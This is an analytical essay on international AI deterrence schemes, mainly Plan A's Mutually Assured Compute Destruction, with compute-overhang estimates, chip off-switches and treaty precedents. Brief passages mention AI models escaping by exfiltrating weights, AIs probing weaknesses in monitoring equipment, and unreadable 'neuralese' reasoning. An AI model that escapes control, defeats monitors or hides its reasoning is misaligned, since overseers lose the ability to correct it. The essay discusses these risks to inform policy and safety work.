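This is good evidence that drones can put a large data centre out of use for at least six months. It is much weaker evidence that strikes could stop a country's AI development. The sites provided general cloud services, Amazon has 39 regions around the world, and it still planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Iran was already at war and was attacking sites in smaller neighbouring states, so the case is little evidence of whether China would bomb data centres in Virginia in peacetime.

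The attack has also encouraged the kind of protection that states are supposed to avoid under MAIM. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A government that builds them for ordinary military reasons would also make its AI projects harder for rivals to see and sabotage.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

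Some RAND researchers would make that protection the main policy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep up in AI development so that neither becomes desperate. They would also disperse and protect their data centres and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks. He thinks this is closer to what kept the nuclear peace, since each side would know that the other could survive a first strike and respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise hope that a more resilient AI industry would discourage attacks.

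Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country control over the others. If he is right, sabotage is a dangerous response to a problem that is unlikely to arise. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce a sudden and decisive lead, and that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Under their assumptions, a government could put little trust in a promise not to attack when it most needed to rely on one.

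Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike first, and it doesn't require governments to judge which of a rival's runs are dangerous. But it does nothing to stop a rival, or a country's own companies, from losing control of an AI. It could also close off a later treaty, because buried and scattered chips would be much harder for inspectors to count.

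## Agreeing in advance to destroy each other's chips

Governments could deliberately put their data centres where a rival can destroy them, instead of burying them. The AI Futures Project makes this a central feature of Plan A and calls it Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD). The United States and China would agree beforehand that, if the slowdown collapsed, each could destroy the AI chips the other had built since the deal began.

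After the plan appeared in July 2026, Hendrycks complained that it restated MAIM without credit. He had raised this with its authors before publication. They called the omission an oversight and promised to add a footnote. Unlike MAIM, MACD requires an agreement, applies mainly to new chips and the industry that makes them, and is meant to be nearly bloodless.

### Why a slowdown could make a later race faster

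Under Plan A, governments would restrict new algorithms while companies kept building data centres. The extra chips would serve customers and let developers use safer methods that need more computing power. But if the deal collapsed, companies could switch all those chips to AI research at once. This compute overhang could make the renewed race much faster than the one the deal had stopped.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, works out how much faster in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He uses the AI Futures Project's own forecasts, in which the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If it would have taken a year in 2030, then:

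length = 1 year ÷ 5ᵏ, where *k* is the number of tenfold rises

By 2033 there have been two tenfold rises, so the explosion takes a twenty-fifth of a year, or about two weeks. By 2040 there have been four, and it takes 14 hours.

The factor of five is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Applying that range to increases in compute gives:

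| Speed-up per tenfold rise | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 figures extrapolate far from the estimate. Some experiments take days no matter how many chips a company has, because each step depends on the one before. But even a month would leave governments very little time to notice the explosion, agree on what it meant and respond.

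Algorithms would build up too, because companies could research dangerous methods under Plan A as long as they published them. An international consortium would decide which methods were allowed, and a country that broke the deal could immediately start using all the banned ones. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

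How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson notes that if a race is already 99 per cent likely to cause extinction, speeding it up cannot make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the extra chips could create a new danger.

Many algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs, which is one reason to doubt that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that this makes little difference, but he wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

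### Which chips a rival could destroy

Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rivals' reach. The stored compute would match what the country had before the deal, so destroying everything else would return the race roughly to its starting point. In a footnote, Davidson gives the shares for 2040:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute before destruction | 35% | 20% | 45% |
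| Compute in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

China has a little over half as much compute as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards. Carrying out the punishment would therefore leave China much weaker relative to the United States, whichever of them had broken the agreement, so the threat does not deter both sides equally. The rest of the world's relative position would worsen the most, even if it had no part in the dispute.

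Kokotajlo described two ways to put the new chips at risk in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and he would use both. One is an off switch held by the other country. Every new American chip would stop working unless it regularly received a coded message from China, and every new Chinese chip would stop working without one from the United States.

The other is to build the data centres in third countries. American companies would build in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese companies would build in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could send troops to seize its rival's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips first to keep the enemy from getting them.

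He prefers this to missile strikes on northern Virginia, which could easily start a world war. Seizing data centres in Mongolia would still be frightening, but he hopes it could serve as "an off-ramp from World War III". The off switch is less violent, but it might contain a flaw nobody had found, whereas troops are harder to fool.

### Why this differs from nuclear deterrence

Suppose the United States breaks the deal and starts an intelligence explosion. Both countries still have all their chips, and each must decide whether to destroy the other's.

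| | United States destroys China's new chips | United States leaves them alone |
|---|---|---|
| **China destroys America's new chips** | Both fall back on stored chips | Only the United States falls back on stored chips |
| **China leaves them alone** | Only China falls back on stored chips | Both keep their chips, and the United States races with a head start |

China would like only the United States to lose its chips, but the United States would probably retaliate. Davidson argues that, in practice, China has to choose between both countries losing their chips and neither losing them.

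A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has already lost much of what it wanted to protect, so it has relatively little more to lose by firing back. Under MACD, the country that has to punish a breach still has an intact economy and can expect to lose its own chips if it acts. The fear of losing them could keep both sides from destroying anything, even after one has cheated. Davidson points out that this is the opposite of what Plan A needs.

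The bottom left-hand outcome is also dangerous. A country planning to cheat would want to destroy its rival's chips as soon as the rival noticed. The rival would know this and might strike on weaker evidence to avoid losing the chance. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* compares the data centres to valuable hostages under "use-it-or-lose-it pressures". Nuclear powers have reduced this pressure by hiding missiles in submarines that can survive an attack. Under MACD, the data centres have to stay vulnerable, so countries would instead need to protect their ability to destroy each other's chips.

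### Noticing a breach in time

If an explosion would take two weeks, inspectors who needed three days to confirm a breach would use up a fifth of that time. In those three days, the cheating country could copy its model's weights and its best research to another site and start the next race ahead of everyone else. Davidson thinks highly reliable detection would be very difficult, especially if it had millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. He suggests that all countries train their AIs to refuse such work, though AIs would also have to study those weaknesses to fix them.

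Kokotajlo's answer relies on Plan A's public research logs exposing a dangerous project almost immediately. It is strong if the logs are accurate, but weaker in the case Davidson has in mind, where a government has tampered with the equipment that produces them.

Plan A would make it harder to smuggle out model weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, the network connections would be so slow that sending a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These precautions are mainly meant to stop an AI from escaping. A government that controlled the guards could get around the precautions more easily, so foreign inspectors would have to stand at the doors too.

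As with MAIM, governments may disagree about whether anyone has crossed the line. A critic of the AI Futures Project compares the evidence of an intelligence explosion to a verdict from a panel of quarrelling experts. A data centre that stopped publishing its logs would be a clearer signal, but a broken cable could also interrupt the logs.

### Destroying enough of the chips

Destroying only part of the world's compute would achieve little. In 2033 the world would have 100 times as much compute as in 2030. If MACD destroyed 90 per cent of it, ten times the 2030 amount would remain, and an explosion would take about ten weeks, compared with a year at the 2030 level. To slow it to a year again, countries would have to destroy 99 per cent. By 2040 they would have to destroy 99.99 per cent, because destroying 99 per cent would still leave enough compute for an explosion in two weeks.

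The cheating country might also resist. Davidson imagines it secretly disabling the off switches, disrupting its rival's forces and flying in troops to defend its data centres. He would therefore ban each country from keeping a military presence near its own data centres. The ban would help with troops stationed nearby, but a large air force can cover great distances in a day.

Cutting the electricity would not be a reliable substitute for destroying the chips. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that American officials could not lawfully and quickly cut power to a rogue AI even in their own country. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. A treaty could give a foreign government clearer legal authority, but that government would still have to shut off the backup power.

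A third AI power would make the arrangement even harder. If Europe caught up, it might have to put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's chips by itself and would have to trust China to do its part. Davidson warns that China and Europe might instead cooperate on an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

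### Whether a government would go through with it

Davidson worries most about this problem. A government that triggered MACD would suffer a certain and enormous loss to prevent a disaster that some of its own officials might not believe in. Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because chip factories could soon refill them and robots could soon rebuild the factories. Countries would therefore have to keep their factories and robots in special zones where rivals could destroy them too. By then, he thinks, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

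This would probably be very unpopular, judging by other figures from the scenario. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. Astral Codex Ten reports that the government ties the citizens' dividend to compute, and that the dividend reaches $1.6 million a person in 2035. An American president who destroyed China's chips and lost America's in return would take away most voters' income. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against MACD.

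Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge but thinks this is good. If destroying chips were cheap, governments might do it over a tariff dispute. He wants it to cost so much that they would do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival gaining the power to conquer them.

Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president favours AI, alignment research has made real progress, and some companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine. They are "too chicken" to destroy the data centres, so the United States goes ahead. He thinks this is still better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to do safety research and examine the companies' arguments.

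This reply is only partly convincing. The extra years would be valuable, but the final race would be many times faster than without the deal. Kokotajlo reasons that if governments don't destroy the chips, they must think the risk is fairly low. But they might also hold back because they are divided, afraid of losing the next election, or still discussing it when the explosion ends.

The threat weakens over time as the economy comes to depend more on AI. As a rough illustration, suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would cost it the equivalent of 50 years of national income, and that losing its chips would cost two years. Destroying the chips is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points (2 ÷ 50). If losing the chips would instead cost ten years of income, the reduction has to exceed 20 points. The overhang is also largest when the economy depends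 most on AI, so governments have the most reason not to act at that point.

Davidson suggests that, as the overhang grows, countries could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable and the destruction much faster, but it would also remove the chance for a person to notice a mistake. Suppose each side's system checked for a breach every hour and raised a false alarm once in a million checks. Over ten years, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that at least one of them would wrongly trigger MACD.

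### Disputes that do not justify destruction

Most disagreements would be about research that is worrying but not obviously catastrophic. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Such a model could change after testing, so its safety case would no longer hold. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

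The critic of the AI Futures Project doubts that either government would give its main rival the power to cripple its economy under a deal that left so much to bargaining. The critic asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" The plan's proponents reply that they considered how much structure to impose and would happily adopt something better, but they still think openness and MACD would be an improvement even without further rules.

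A government might also trigger MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips. An erratic president might do it in a rage. Kokotajlo relies on the enormous cost to deter this, but the two sides would not bear that cost equally.

Off switches could allow a milder response. A country could withhold the messages for a tenth of its rival's chips for a week, which would hurt but do no permanent damage. This would give governments an option between tariffs and destroying the economy. But they might use it often, and a rival might answer each small shutdown with a larger one.

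### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be no growing stock of chips to destroy. If the deal collapsed, companies could start building again, but that would take time, and the first weeks of the race would be much less dangerous.

The main drawback is that progress through software is probably less safe. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, but those without it might turn to "neuralese", a more efficient kind of reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers, where people can't read it. Kokotajlo also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, not larger versions of familiar ones.

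He adds that people can scrap chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips could also provide compute for safety. If a reliable alignment method needed ten times as much compute, Plan A's growth rate in the early 2030s, about fivefold a year, would supply it in less than a year and a half. With a fixed number of chips, the same method would make everything ten times slower.

Hidden chips also matter more under a freeze. Suppose 1.5 per cent of the world's chips escape the count in 2030 and no more are hidden after that. By 2033, under Plan A, the total has grown 100-fold and the hidden chips make up only 0.015 per cent of it. Under a freeze they still make up 1.5 per cent, and they become more useful every time a better algorithm leaks. Davidson would reduce the leaks by strengthening security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or specially designed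 chips.

Davidson's best argument for a freeze is that it keeps more options open. Governments that freeze hardware first can still build more chips later if software turns out to be too dangerous. If they build chips first and then find that they can't reliably detect a breach, they would have to destroy hugely valuable property to change course. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with the freeze.

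The two sides are close to agreement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks limiting compute might also be easier to enforce. He lists "GPU arms control", a treaty limiting how many chips each country owns or adds, among the plans that deserve a full scenario.

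### How quickly the chips would come back

Epoch AI's tally of chip sales put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents at about the end of 2025, with each newer chip counting as several H100s. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI progress with compute growing by about 180 per cent a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, it would reach about 42 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. At that price the stock would be worth about $1.7 trillion, although replacing it would cost less because newer chips provide more computing power for the money.

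The harm from losing the chips would exceed their price, because companies already have trouble getting enough compute. Demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

Rapid growth also means most chips are new. If the stock grew by 180 per cent a year, factories would have made 64 per cent of it in the past 12 months. If a government destroyed every chip but spared the factories, the factories could replace the whole stock in about a year and a half without increasing production.

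In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year up to 2033, so by then the factories would be producing the equivalent of the entire 2030 stock every four or five days. This supports Davidson's point that destroying the data centres alone would gain very little time.

China would probably recover more slowly than the United States if both had to replace their chips today. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing wants 80 per cent of the chips in a planned national network to be Chinese, but that limited local production could hold the project back. That gives China another reason not to destroy American chips and lose its own in return.

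### Whether foreign-held off switches could work

In the simplest design, each chip contains a secure clock or counter and a key for checking the rival's signature. The rival sends a signed message that names the chip and lets it run for a fixed period. Each message includes a new number, so the owner cannot reuse an old message. The rival doesn't need to see what the chip is doing.

Choosing how long each message stays valid is difficult. If it lasts a day, a country that breaks the deal can use its chips for up to 24 hours after the last message. That would be tolerable in 2033, when an explosion might take two weeks, but not in 2040, when it might take 14 hours. If each message lasts only ten minutes, a damaged undersea cable could shut down much of the economy.

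The owner also keeps the chip. With enough time and skilled engineers, a government might open it and bypass the lock, so switching a chip off is less safe than destroying it. These controls are still far from ready, and the country that designs a chip could hide a way around them.

Nvidia opposes the idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would be a gift to hackers, and compared it with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government access and turned out to have security flaws. The objection is serious because one stolen signing key could let a criminal group or a third country impersonate the rival, and an attack on the system that sends the messages could stop millions of chips at once.

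American lawmakers have so far aimed for much less. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. It would help the American government find chips smuggled to China. MACD would need a law that gave China control over American companies' chips, which would be much harder to pass.

China is also suspicious of hidden controls in chips. In July 2025, after American calls for tracking features, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door. MACD would require both governments to openly accept the kind of control they already fear a rival might secretly install.

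### Whether other countries would host the data centres

Kokotajlo would choose other countries if Canada and Mongolia refused. He expects many governments to want the role because it would bring money and influence. Mongolia has almost no AI industry, so it could ask for a share of the data centres and the right to see what happened inside them. It would also gain the power to destroy them, since they would be on its territory.

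Others find this unrealistic. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by Mowshowitz, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked. Friedman complains that the plan treats the hosts as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests.

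Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, also caution that a government does not control an AI business merely because foreign companies operate it on that government's territory. Mongolia's influence would depend on what the treaty allowed and on whether Mongolian forces could enter the buildings. A small country between two nuclear powers might take on the danger without gaining much influence.

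Building data centres looks more economical in Canada than in Mongolia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks countries by how attractive they are for data centres, and finds that a one-year delay would drop the United States below Canada. It estimates that such a delay costs a typical American 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If building abroad delayed 10,000 megawatts of projects by a year, it would cost more than $50 billion at that rate.

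Mongolia would need a new electricity system. A million AI chips drawing 1.5 kilowatts each would use 1,500 megawatts, roughly what all its power stations can produce today. Mongolia is also landlocked between Russia and China, so American equipment sent by land or sea would have to cross one of them. China could easily cut off the sites, which would suit MACD but make American companies very reluctant to invest.

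### Precedents for verified destruction

Rival states have watched each other destroy valuable weapons before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles in three years, and each had inspectors in the other country. Under START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, American crews cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph. In July 2023, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

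These cases show that inspectors can reliably confirm destruction when the owner cooperates. But destruction can be slow, and the chemical weapons were not gone until 16 years after the original deadline. START and its successor held for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten.

In each of those cases, a country destroyed its own weapons over several years because it had decided it could do without them, whereas under MACD a rival would destroy a country's most productive property within hours, when relations were at their worst. Neither side would have time for careful inspections. Satellite images might show a ruined data centre in Mongolia, but not whether trucks had taken the best chips away the night before.

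The chip industry offers a closer parallel. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This suggests that companies can accept an off switch on extremely valuable equipment. But only the maker and the owner control this switch, and its purpose is to keep the machines from an enemy.

Time may also be short. In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, but ronbodkin reports that by November 2026 the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top human experts was July 2027. Dean and Larsen therefore propose capping research compute at 15 per cent from January 2027, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Governments could use that year to set up Plan A or a full shutdown.

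MACD would not have to be complete when the deal began, because the overhang would start at zero. But the overhang would grow quickly. If engineers took two years to produce a trustworthy off switch and compute grew fivefold each year, companies would end up with 25 times as much compute as when the deal began, nearly all of it on chips without the switch. Governments would have to hold back new chips until the switch was ready, or install them from the start in data centres that a rival could reach.
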